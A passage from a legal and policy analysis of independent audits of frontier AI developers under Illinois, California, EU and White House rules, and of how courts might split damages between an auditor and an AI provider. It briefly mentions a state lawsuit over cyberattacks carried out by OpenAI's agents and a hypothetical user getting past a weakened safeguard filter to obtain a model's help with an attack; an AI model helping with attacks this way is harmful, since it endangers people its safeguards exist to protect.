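The auditor judges a developer largely against its own promises, because the Act requires the developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards but sets no minimum for either. In the earlier invented example, the developer promised that its safeguards would block 99% of dangerous requests, then released a product that blocked 96.8%. An Illinois auditor would have to report this if the deviation was material. If the developer had promised only to "take test results into account", the same release might have complied. Developers therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, although anyone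 can read the published text and criticise it.

The statute also limits the audit to Section 10, which contains the framework, the transparency reports that accompany new models and a ban on misleading statements. The law firm Skadden, in a note on Mondaq, describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations. But the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are outside Section 10. An auditor can examine how the framework deals with incidents, but would need a wider contract to check whether the company reported each one on time.

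### Who can do the work in Illinois

One complaint about the Act is that the profession it relies on doesn't exist yet. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants have standards by that name, but they wrote them for financial statements. Those standards don't explain how to decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate, a question few people could answer.

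Legislators partly addressed the complaint. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that they amended the bill to clarify the auditor's qualifications and postpone the start from 2027 to 2028, in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. The final text requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could probably meet this test by hiring a few specialists. That makes the law workable by 2028, but the Act doesn't create a body to approve auditors or repeat a sample of their work, so nobody may notice if the specialists play only a small part in an audit.

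Under the Act, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Auditors in Gujarat misreported pollution under the same conditions. The Act has no waiting period for staff who move between the two companies. It also doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling advice to the developer, although the audit report must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it.

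The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This should be enough for a thorough check of documents, but the Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct tests of a model, so an auditor should secure both in its contract. To protect secrets, the developer may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials, and can insist that the auditor work on its premises. An auditor who keeps few notes will find it hard to prove later that it was careful.

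The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and conclude whether the company has "substantially complied". It must also explain the auditor's methods, describe any material deviations and be signed by the lead auditor. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It makes the redactions itself and must explain them as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. But the Act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some.

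### After a bad report in Illinois

The attorney general can use a negative report as evidence, but the report doesn't oblige the developer to withdraw a model, delay the next one or carry out the auditor's recommendations. A developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if it breaks its own framework, skips the audit, misses an incident report or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance.

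These sums are small for the companies concerned. The maximum first penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. It is also about the minimum Brundage and colleagues expect a second-level audit to cost, so a developer could skip its first serious audit and lose little money. The bad publicity would probably matter more, and penalties for several violations in one year could add up.

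The Act's penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor that certifies compliance without checking it faces no penalty under the Act. A lenient report could still help the auditor's client, because the ban on misleading statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer could cite a clean audit as its reason for believing that it complied.

Injured people can't sue under the Act, because only the attorney general may enforce it. But it leaves their rights under other law intact, so they could still try to sue the auditor for negligence. Illinois courts generally treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, and a claimant might argue that an auditor who ignored accepted standards had breached one. The claimant would still need to show that the auditor owed them a duty and caused the harm.

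Federal action could change the Illinois rules before the first audit. Skadden notes that Illinois passed the Act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The Act also lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. One condition is that the federal rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a federal law limited to disclosure wouldn't qualify.

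### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws that focus on auditors rather than developers. AB 1405 controls who may sell certain AI audits. SB 813 lets the state recognise more expert auditors as "independent verification organisations". Neither law requires developers to hire these auditors.

From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must register. The definition includes audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework required by California's 2025 transparency law would probably count. A study of whether a model can deceive its users might not, so an organisation that only tests models may not need to register.

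A law-firm summary on Mondaq gives the main conditions. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or accept an audit when a financial or other interest could reasonably impair their objectivity. They can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the audited company, was materially responsible for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Each report must state its scope, results and limitations, remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years.

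California's retention rule would help a court reconstruct an audit long afterwards, but it may make it harder for an auditor to use one audit for both California and Illinois. A developer could use its rights under the Illinois Act to stop the auditor from keeping documents that California requires it to keep. The auditor and developer could agree to leave the records in a secure archive at the developer, with guaranteed access for the auditor, if California accepts that as retention.

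Legislators weakened one independence rule in AB 1405 before passing the bill. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that an early text barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. An auditor could therefore write a favorable report and apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

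The public can report misconduct to the Government Operations Agency, which runs the registry. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general or another authority. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the independence and reporting rules, and the state accountancy board handles complaints about them. An auditor who loses its registration can no longer do covered audits in California. That is a far more serious threat to auditors than anything in the Illinois Act, but it does not compensate anyone who was harmed.

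SB 813 adds the voluntary tier. To become a verification organisation, an auditor must satisfy the agency about its expertise, methods and independence. It can charge market rates, but not a fee that depends on its findings. In its procedures for suspending or ending a designation, the agency must consider conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, misrepresentations in audit reports and other failings. BSA, the software trade group, criticised the bill for setting few objective minimum qualifications. The criticism is fair, since legislators left the agency to write the criteria that will determine the quality of the scheme.

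### What an audit does for a provider in a Californian court

The first versions of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to buy audits. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the bill as granting civil immunity for harm caused by models that a state-approved private body had certified. The successive texts reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators removed that protection in stages.

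At first, certification was an affirmative defence, so a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by proving that its model was certified at the time. The next version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which a court would have accepted unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators later dropped the presumption.

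The enacted law has one sentence on lawsuits. In a case about harm from someone's development, modification or use of AI, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The wording refers to whether the audit was performed, not to its result, and it favours neither side. A provider could present the audit as a sign of care, and an injured person could use the same audit to show that the provider knew about a fault and didn't fix it.

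The summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but describes the provision's meaning as unclear. A court would probably have considered a relevant audit under the ordinary rules of evidence anyway. The provision mainly prevents either side from arguing that the audit settles the case. It applies only to audits done under the identified standards, so a provider that buys a quick private check can't rely on it.

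The sentence also doesn't protect the auditor, because the auditor's alleged fault would be a careless examination, not the development or use of a model. Under SB 813, failure to meet one of its standards also doesn't by itself create liability. An injured person who wanted to sue a Californian auditor would therefore have to rely on general negligence law, as in Illinois.

### The governor's order and the November report

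Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to open the auditor registry.

The order also directed the agency to consult national experts on whether California should go further by placing verifiers inside frontier laboratories, requiring independent verification of safety frameworks and risk assessments, creating a verified "kill switch" for frontier models, or widening the definition of reportable incidents.

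The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November 2026. Its central recommendation, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), is that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. This would fill the largest gap in the Illinois approach, which is that each developer writes most of the standard for its own audit.

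Under the recommendations, licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and assess developers continuously. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that they would give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and the developer could challenge the order in court. Adverse audit findings could therefore lead to an emergency shutdown, which no American audit law allows today.

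The report also addresses auditors' dependence on their clients. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would consider assigning auditors to developers, and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or expertise. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. State assignment would relieve much of that pressure. It would also limit the competition for clients that Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts consulted, sought in her 2023 proposal for licensed private regulators.

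Another proposal would add a surcharge to audit fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service. Unlike the pooled payment that others have suggested, this money would not go to auditors.

The recommendations have no legal force. California's legislators could introduce bills to adopt them once the legislature returned to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. The state can already act against developers. In the week of the report's release, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

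New York has no comparable rules for auditors. Its RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, is chiefly a disclosure law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* confirms that neither New York nor California has an equivalent of the Illinois audit duty. An auditor could still check a developer against the safety documents it publishes in New York.

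### The European Union can do the testing itself

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act's preamble mentions independent external testing as one option, but Article 55 doesn't require the provider to hire an outside auditor.

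The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is more demanding. It is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that the company's risk management is adequate. An internal audit team "or equivalent" supports that person, with external assurance "as appropriate". These qualifications are loose enough that a signatory could argue that a small team with another title is equivalent, or that external assurance isn't appropriate yet.

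The commitment on testing models is firmer. Besides running their own tests, signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, technical skill and good information security, and the provider must give them adequate access and time. The provider may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their test runs without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test questions.

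A provider can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a comparable one whose risks the provider has already assessed. The second is when the provider searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic while there are so few evaluators, but a provider might also receive no suitable applications because it offers poor terms.

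The Code therefore gives outsiders a larger role than Illinois does in testing models, and a smaller one in auditing companies. An evaluator under the Code measures particular dangers and doesn't have to sign a conclusion on whether the company kept its promises. Evaluations are timed to the provider's risk assessments instead of taking place annually. Before releasing a model, the provider normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks, and it generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. The report includes external evaluators' findings where confidentiality permits, but the evaluators keep control over publication of those findings. The provider publishes a summary of the report only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

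Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from a provider, and under Article 92 it can evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint experts independent of AI providers to carry out the evaluation, and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission does not need the provider to approve these experts, so it avoids the main weakness of an audit by invitation. But Article 92 provides for evaluations only in particular circumstances and does not require regular inspection of every model.

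If a model fails, the Commission can require the provider to comply with the law or reduce the risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access or supplying misleading information.

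These fines don't apply to an external evaluator that makes a mistake. The evaluator's client could sue under the contract, but an injured third party would have to rely on national law, and the EU's Product Liability Directive is aimed at those who make and supply products.

### Washington relies on a promise

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, comes closest in structure to the proposal to join internal and external audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to maintain internal controls, a separate internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. At each company, someone who doesn't manage the models should therefore see the auditor's findings.

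The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that abandoned its external audit would face no penalty under the accord. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would be taking a legal risk.

A more ambitious claim about the accord is that directors who ignore an auditor's findings could be personally liable. Any such liability would come from ordinary company law. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who fail in bad faith to oversee the company. The shareholders must show that the directors made no effort to set up a reporting system, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Directors who read a finding, discuss it and make an honest mistake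 are not normally liable.

The Boeing case shows that this can matter after a safety failure. After the 737 MAX crashes, shareholders argued that the board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety and had not treated the first crash as a warning. A Delaware court allowed the claim to proceed in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. The passengers' families received nothing from the settlement, because this kind of lawsuit recovers the company's losses.

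The accord could make a similar claim against an AI company's directors easier to prove. A board committee that receives an auditor's report can't plausibly deny knowing what was in it. This gives directors a reason to act on serious findings, but it does much less to make the auditor careful, since the directors have no warning to ignore if the auditor misses the problem.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The government would be the examiner, with far more power than an auditor has in Illinois. The VET AI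 Act, first introduced in 2024, would only have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for internal and external assurance. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### The rules compared

A developer covered by all these rules could combine much of the work. One audit could check a common safety framework for Illinois and also follow a standard identified in California. California's agency must try to avoid duplication and accept substantially similar audits where it can. The same auditor could test models for the EU's Code if it had the technical skill. The auditor would still need to write separate conclusions, because the criteria differ between regimes.

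The table shows the position in December 2026. It omits New York, which requires no audit.

| | Illinois | California | European Union | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo an audit | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | Nobody; audits are voluntary | No external audit duty in the Act; Code signatories accept internal assurance and outside evaluation | The six signatories, by promise only |
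| Against what | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | State law or standards identified under SB 813 | Article 55 and, for signatories, the Code | The company's internal controls |
| By whom | A competent third party that the developer chooses and pays | Registered auditors for covered audits from 2029; designated verification organisations are optional | The provider and, under the Code, independent evaluators; the Commission can also test models | An internal team and an external auditor |
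| How often | Every year from 2028 | No fixed interval | With the provider's risk assessments; the Commission when it has grounds | No enforceable schedule |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | No general duty to publish audit reports | Summaries where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | No enforceable duty to publish |
| After a failed audit | No automatic duty to stop; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for underlying violations | No automatic penalty; the audit may be evidence in court | The Commission can order changes, restrict or recall a model, and fine the provider | No penalty; directors may face claims under company law |
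| Penalties for the auditor | None in the Act | Loss of registration or designation; referral to the attorney general | None in the AI Act | None |
| Lawsuits against the auditor | No claim under the Act; other law still applies | No new claim; general negligence law applies | Contract and national law | Contract and state law |

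## Dividing the damages between auditor and provider

No current audit law gives injured people a new claim against an auditor, so they would have to prove negligence under the general law, which courts developed for accountants, inspectors and manufacturers. If they succeeded, a court would then decide the auditor's share of the loss and who pays if one party can't.

The invented provider from the section on internal audit promised that its safeguards would block at least 99% of dangerous requests, but released a product that blocked 96.8%. Suppose an external auditor certified, without checking which filter was live, that the product met the 99% rule, and a user then got the model's help with an attack that injured hundreds of people.

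The claim against the provider is fairly strong. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that American law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care towards everyone they foreseeably put at risk, including people with whom they have no contract. The claim against the auditor is harder to make, because the auditor didn't build or release the model.

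### Does an auditor owe strangers a duty?

In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified the accounts of a rubber importer and supplied 32 copies for it to show to lenders and others. The accounts showed a net worth of over $1 million, but the importer was insolvent. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on the accounts to lend it money and lost much of it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let Ultramares recover for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a careless slip would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court did let Ultramares pursue a fraud claim, which could succeed if the accountants did not genuinely believe what they certified.

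Cardozo's fear applies at least as well to an AI auditor, whose report may concern a model with hundreds of millions of users. But Ultramares had lost money, and courts have long been more willing to protect people from physical injury than from financial loss. In 1916, Cardozo ruled that a carmaker owed a duty to a driver hurt by a defective wheel, although the driver had bought the car from a dealer.

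Two sections of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* reflect this distinction. The Restatement is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Many courts follow it, although it isn't binding.

Section 552 deals with financial loss. A business that carelessly supplies false information can be liable to people who justifiably relied on it, but usually only to a limited group that it meant to guide or knew its client would pass the information to. A bank that read the audit report before buying the model might qualify. The people injured in the test case would not, because they had never heard of the report. When someone has a public duty to give the information, liability extends to everyone the duty is meant to protect. A claimant could argue that this rule covers Illinois's compulsory audits, but the Illinois Act requires the developer,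 not the auditor, to publish the report, and the claimant would still need to have relied on it.

Section 324A deals with physical harm and is more promising for outsiders. It covers anyone who performs a service for a client that they should recognise as necessary to protect other people. An outsider injured by careless work can sue whoever performed it if the carelessness increased the risk, if that person had taken over a duty the client owed to the outsider, or if the harm resulted from the client's or the outsider's reliance on the service.

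In the test case, the auditor probably didn't increase the risk, because the weak filter was already in use. An auditor also doesn't normally take over the provider's duty to make its safeguards work. The remaining basis for liability is reliance. If the provider skipped its own check of the live filter because it expected the auditor to do one, the injured people could have a claim even if they didn't know the auditor existed. If the provider bought the certificate only to impress customers and ignored its contents, they probably wouldn't have a claim. An auditor is therefore more exposed to liability when its client takes audits seriously, which is an odd result for a rule meant to protect the public.

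American courts have sometimes held certifiers responsible to the public. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman had relied on *Good Housekeeping*'s seal of approval when she bought a pair of shoes, and then slipped while wearing them. A California court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher. A provider that advertises its audit could lead customers, but not bystanders, to rely on it in the same way. An audit law could remove the uncertainty by stating that the auditor owes a duty of care to the people whom the audited risks could injure.

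### How careful the auditor has to be

Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. It also cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

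An AI auditor therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors skip the same checks. In the test case, comparing the tested configuration with the live one would have taken very little time, and the possible harm was enormous. The claim against the auditor is even stronger if its report described a check it never made. The claim is much weaker if the auditor missed a secret model during a short engagement with black-box access, because a careful auditor would probably have missed it too.

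### The breast-implant cases

The most relevant litigation about a certifier's duty to third parties concerns breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its notified body. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval several times. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a decision of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, PIP began filling implants in October 2002 with a different silicone gel from the one in its approved file. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation the same month, and women seeking compensation then turned to TÜV.

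One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV in Germany for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all necessary steps. The court also found that certification exists to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year.

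French courts disagreed for a decade over whether TÜV was responsible. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV responsible in 2013, an appeal court reversed that ruling, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance.

PIP's purchasing records were crucial because they showed that the company bought none of the approved gel in 2004, though it made about 20,000 implants that year. TÜV's auditors had inspected the purchasing department, and some of them told criminal investigators that checking supplies was among the first steps of such an audit. The court considered the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

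TÜV argued that nobody could have detected the fraud within the task that regulations give to notified bodies, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported in 2018. This is a good defence for an auditor that saw nothing suspicious, but not for one that had access to contradictory figures. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by overlooking a gap between the training runs the provider declared and the computing power the provider used.

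A companion judgment, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), also held TÜV's French sister company liable. The sister company had audited PIP as a subcontractor, and its staff had played down the faults they found, recommended that PIP keep its certificate and grown steadily closer to PIP. Large professional firms that audit AI models may also hire specialist evaluators as subcontractors. Under the French approach, a careless subcontractor could be liable to the public alongside the firm that signs the report.

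The court also accepted claims from women outside the EU, because the CE mark (the EU's mark of conformity) had encouraged people elsewhere to trust the implants. Women could recover damages for anxiety as well as physical injury. These rulings can make a certifier's liability very large. After the 2018 decision, a lawyer for the victims calculated a total of €6 billion, based on €15,000 for each of 400,000 women.

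But an auditor is not responsible for everything its client did. The Cour de cassation partly overturned the appeal rulings because their dates were inconsistent. One appeal court had blamed TÜV for certified implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed it in November 2004. Another had ruled that TÜV had no duty to make surprise visits before September 2006, although the purchasing records had contained warning signs earlier. A court must therefore work out when a careful audit would have revealed the problem and base the auditor's liability on the harm that followed.

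French courts have kept to this approach. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two 2024 rulings that a certifier could be liable if it should have made inspections that could have revealed the defect. The claims against TÜV relied partly on the general fault rule in the French Civil Code, which isn't limited to medical devices. An AI auditor should take these cases seriously if a model it audited harms people in France, although the EU does not require general-purpose models to be certified by notified bodies.

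### Would a better audit have prevented the harm?

An auditor that only failed to warn can always argue that the warning would have changed nothing. That argument was weak for TÜV, because PIP could not put the CE mark on its implants without TÜV's certificate. Few AI auditors can block a product this way. In Illinois, a developer can keep selling a model after an unfavorable report, so a claimant would have to prove that the developer would have acted on the warning from a competent audit.

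The test case shows how difficult that can be. Even if a careful auditor would certainly have noticed the weaker filter, the claimant must still show that the provider would have restored the old filter in time, and that the old filter would have stopped this user.

In the internal auditor's tests, 8 of 1,000 dangerous requests got past the old filter and 32 got past the weaker one. If every request that beats the old filter also beats the weaker one, the old filter would have blocked 24 of the 32 requests that got past the weaker one, or 75%. So if the user asked only once, restoring the old filter would probably have prevented the harm.

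The answer changes if the user keeps trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 96% against the weaker filter and 55% against the old one. The old filter would therefore have stopped only about 43% of the users who succeeded against the weaker one. Courts ordinarily require the claimant to show that careful conduct would more likely than not have prevented the harm, so the claim would fail even though the auditor was just as careless.

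Doubt about the provider's response weakens the claim further. If there was a 60% chance that the provider would have restored the filter in time, the chance that a careful audit would have prevented the harm falls below half even for the user who asked only once, to 45% (75% of 60%). The claimant could strengthen the case with evidence that the provider had promptly fixed earlier findings. Legislators could do more by requiring a provider to correct a serious finding or stop the release. That would protect the public directly and make it much harder for a careless auditor to argue that the provider would have ignored the finding.

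Some American courts compensate patients for the lost chance of a cure, even when the chance was below 50%. If courts extended this to audits, the victims of the persistent user could recover something for the 43% chance they lost. But courts have rarely applied this approach outside medicine.

The auditor may also blame the user who committed the crime. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, misuse by someone else now tends to end a defendant's liability only if it was unforeseeable. An auditor hired to check safeguards against misuse can hardly claim that the misuse was unforeseeable. Some courts have nevertheless protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, and courts could treat AI companies similarly. Some victims may never sue because they don't know that an AI model was involved, for example when a thief uses a stolen password to take their money.

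### Sharing a loss of $1 billion

Suppose the injured people overcome all these obstacles and prove losses of $1 billion. A court or jury then assigns each party a percentage of the fault, based on how badly it behaved and how much it contributed to the harm. No settled formula exists for an AI auditor. If the provider is 90% at fault and the auditor 10%, their shares are $900 million and $100 million.

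How much the victims receive depends on what each party can pay and on the liability rule. The table leaves out legal costs and other creditors.

| Provider can pay | Auditor can pay | Victims recover under proportionate liability | Victims recover under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | $50 million | $950 million | $1 billion |
| The whole loss | $300 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
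| $300 million | $50 million | $350 million | $350 million |
| $300 million | $300 million | $400 million | $600 million |

If the provider is solvent and the auditor has only $50 million, proportionate liability leaves the victims $50 million short, because the provider pays only its own $900 million share and nobody covers the rest of the auditor's $100 million. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full $1 billion from the provider. The provider can then seek $100 million from the auditor through contribution, but it will get only $50 million and so ends up paying $950 million.

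If the auditor has $300 million instead, it can pay its full $100 million share, and the victims receive $1 billion under either rule. The only difference is that joint liability lets them collect everything from the provider, which then recovers $100 million from the auditor, so the final division is the same.

Victims recover less if the provider can pay only $300 million. If the auditor can pay $50 million, they recover $350 million under both rules, because joint liability doesn't increase the total that the two parties can pay.

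Suppose the auditor has $300 million. Under proportionate liability, it pays only its $100 million share, and the victims receive $400 million. Under joint liability, it pays all $300 million, and the victims receive $600 million. The auditor has a right to recover the extra $200 million from the provider, but the provider has nothing left. The auditor has in effect insured the victims against the provider's bankruptcy, even though 90% of the fault was not its own.

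Joint liability therefore helps victims in two of the four cases and makes the auditor pay more than its share in only one. That case is the main reason auditors fear the rule. The providers most likely to be audited now could probably pay $1 billion, but a small developer might not be able to, and a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt any provider.

The rule varies among American states. In most Illinois injury cases, a defendant less than 25% at fault owes only its own share of the damages, except for medical expenses, for which it is jointly liable, so the auditor in this example would have considerable protection. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only proportionately liable for pain and suffering. The rules for auditors of company accounts also differ. Congress moved most federal securities claims towards proportionate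 liability in 1995, while a Chinese court held an auditor jointly liable for investors' whole loss in the 2021 Kangmei case.

The example also leaves out the criminal who used the model. Some states let a jury assign the criminal a share of the fault. If a penniless criminal were 50% at fault, the provider 45% and the auditor 5%, pure proportionate liability would give the victims only $500 million, even if both companies could pay their shares. A legislature that chooses proportionate liability therefore needs to decide whether the fault of a criminal who can't pay reduces what the companies owe.

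### How a contract can undo the rule

The provider and auditor can agree in advance to change how the loss is finally divided between them. If the provider has fully indemnified the auditor and both can pay, the auditor pays its $100 million and recovers it from the provider. The victims still receive $1 billion, but the auditor bears none of the loss.

An indemnity from the provider may help the victims. Under proportionate liability, an auditor with $50 million could use the provider's money to pay the rest of its share, which would raise the victims' recovery from $950 million to $1 billion. But the indemnity also weakens the auditor's reason to be careful. Because it is much less useful if the provider is bankrupt, the auditor would mainly fear making mistakes in auditing companies that might collapse.

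A provider can achieve much the same result by waiving its right to contribution. If the victims collect $1 billion from the provider under joint liability, and the provider has promised not to seek a share from the auditor, the auditor again pays nothing. The waiver may look like an ordinary limit on claims between two businesses, so a regulator that searches contracts only for the word "indemnity" will miss it.

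Having the auditor indemnify the provider would be close to the "liability-washing" that The Future Society warned about. It would also give the provider little protection, since an auditor with $50 million could cover only 5% of a $1 billion loss.

Financial regulation offers a precedent for banning indemnities. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does not consider an accountant independent if a client agrees to indemnify the accountant for the accountant's own negligence. Legislators who want AI auditors to bear part of the loss would need a similar rule, and should extend it to waivers of contribution.

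### The EU's rules on defective products

In Europe, injured people will often have an easier claim against the provider than against the auditor. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

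The directive expressly covers software. Its preamble, cited here from the pre-publication text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers and covers software used through the cloud. A model marketed before 9 December 2026 stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification after that date can bring it under the new ones.

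If a firm builds a defective general-purpose model into a medical app, an injured patient can claim from both the app's manufacturer and the model's provider, which made the defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative can also be liable. Distributors and online platforms can be liable in narrower circumstances. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a firm that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer too. Companies liable for the same injury are jointly and severally liable, and one that has paid can seek recourse from the others under national law.

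Auditors aren't on the directive's list of liable parties, and the directive excludes services as such. An ordinary audit is a service, so an auditor that tests a model and signs a report isn't liable under the directive.

An auditor could still fall under the directive if it does more than audit. If it presents itself as a product's manufacturer by putting its name on the product, it takes on a manufacturer's liability. A seal that reads "audited by" shouldn't have this effect, but a jointly branded safety product might. An auditor that supplies a live filter could also become liable, because the directive treats a connected service as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it and the service is within the manufacturer's control. These risks are another reason to keep auditing separate from consulting.

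Under the directive, a provider's liability to an injured person stays the same even if someone else, such as the auditor, contributed to the damage through an act or omission. In the $1 billion example, a solvent provider would owe the victims all the losses that the directive covers. It could then try to recover some of the money from the auditor, but only under national law or their contract. That contract can't limit the victims' claims against the provider.

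The directive does permit one waiver similar to the contracts described above, in which a manufacturer agrees not to seek recourse from a small company that supplied it with defective software. EU legislators wanted to help small software firms innovate, and the injured person can still collect from the manufacturer. Small audit firms might ask for the same treatment, but their case is weaker, because fear of liability is supposed to make auditors careful.

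A clean audit report is also a poor defence for the provider. The provider can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. It can't prove this just by showing that its own auditor found nothing. The report may even help the claimant, because once a claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. In technically complex cases, the court can also presume that the defect caused the damage. These presumptions don't help to prove that a better audit would have prevented the damage.

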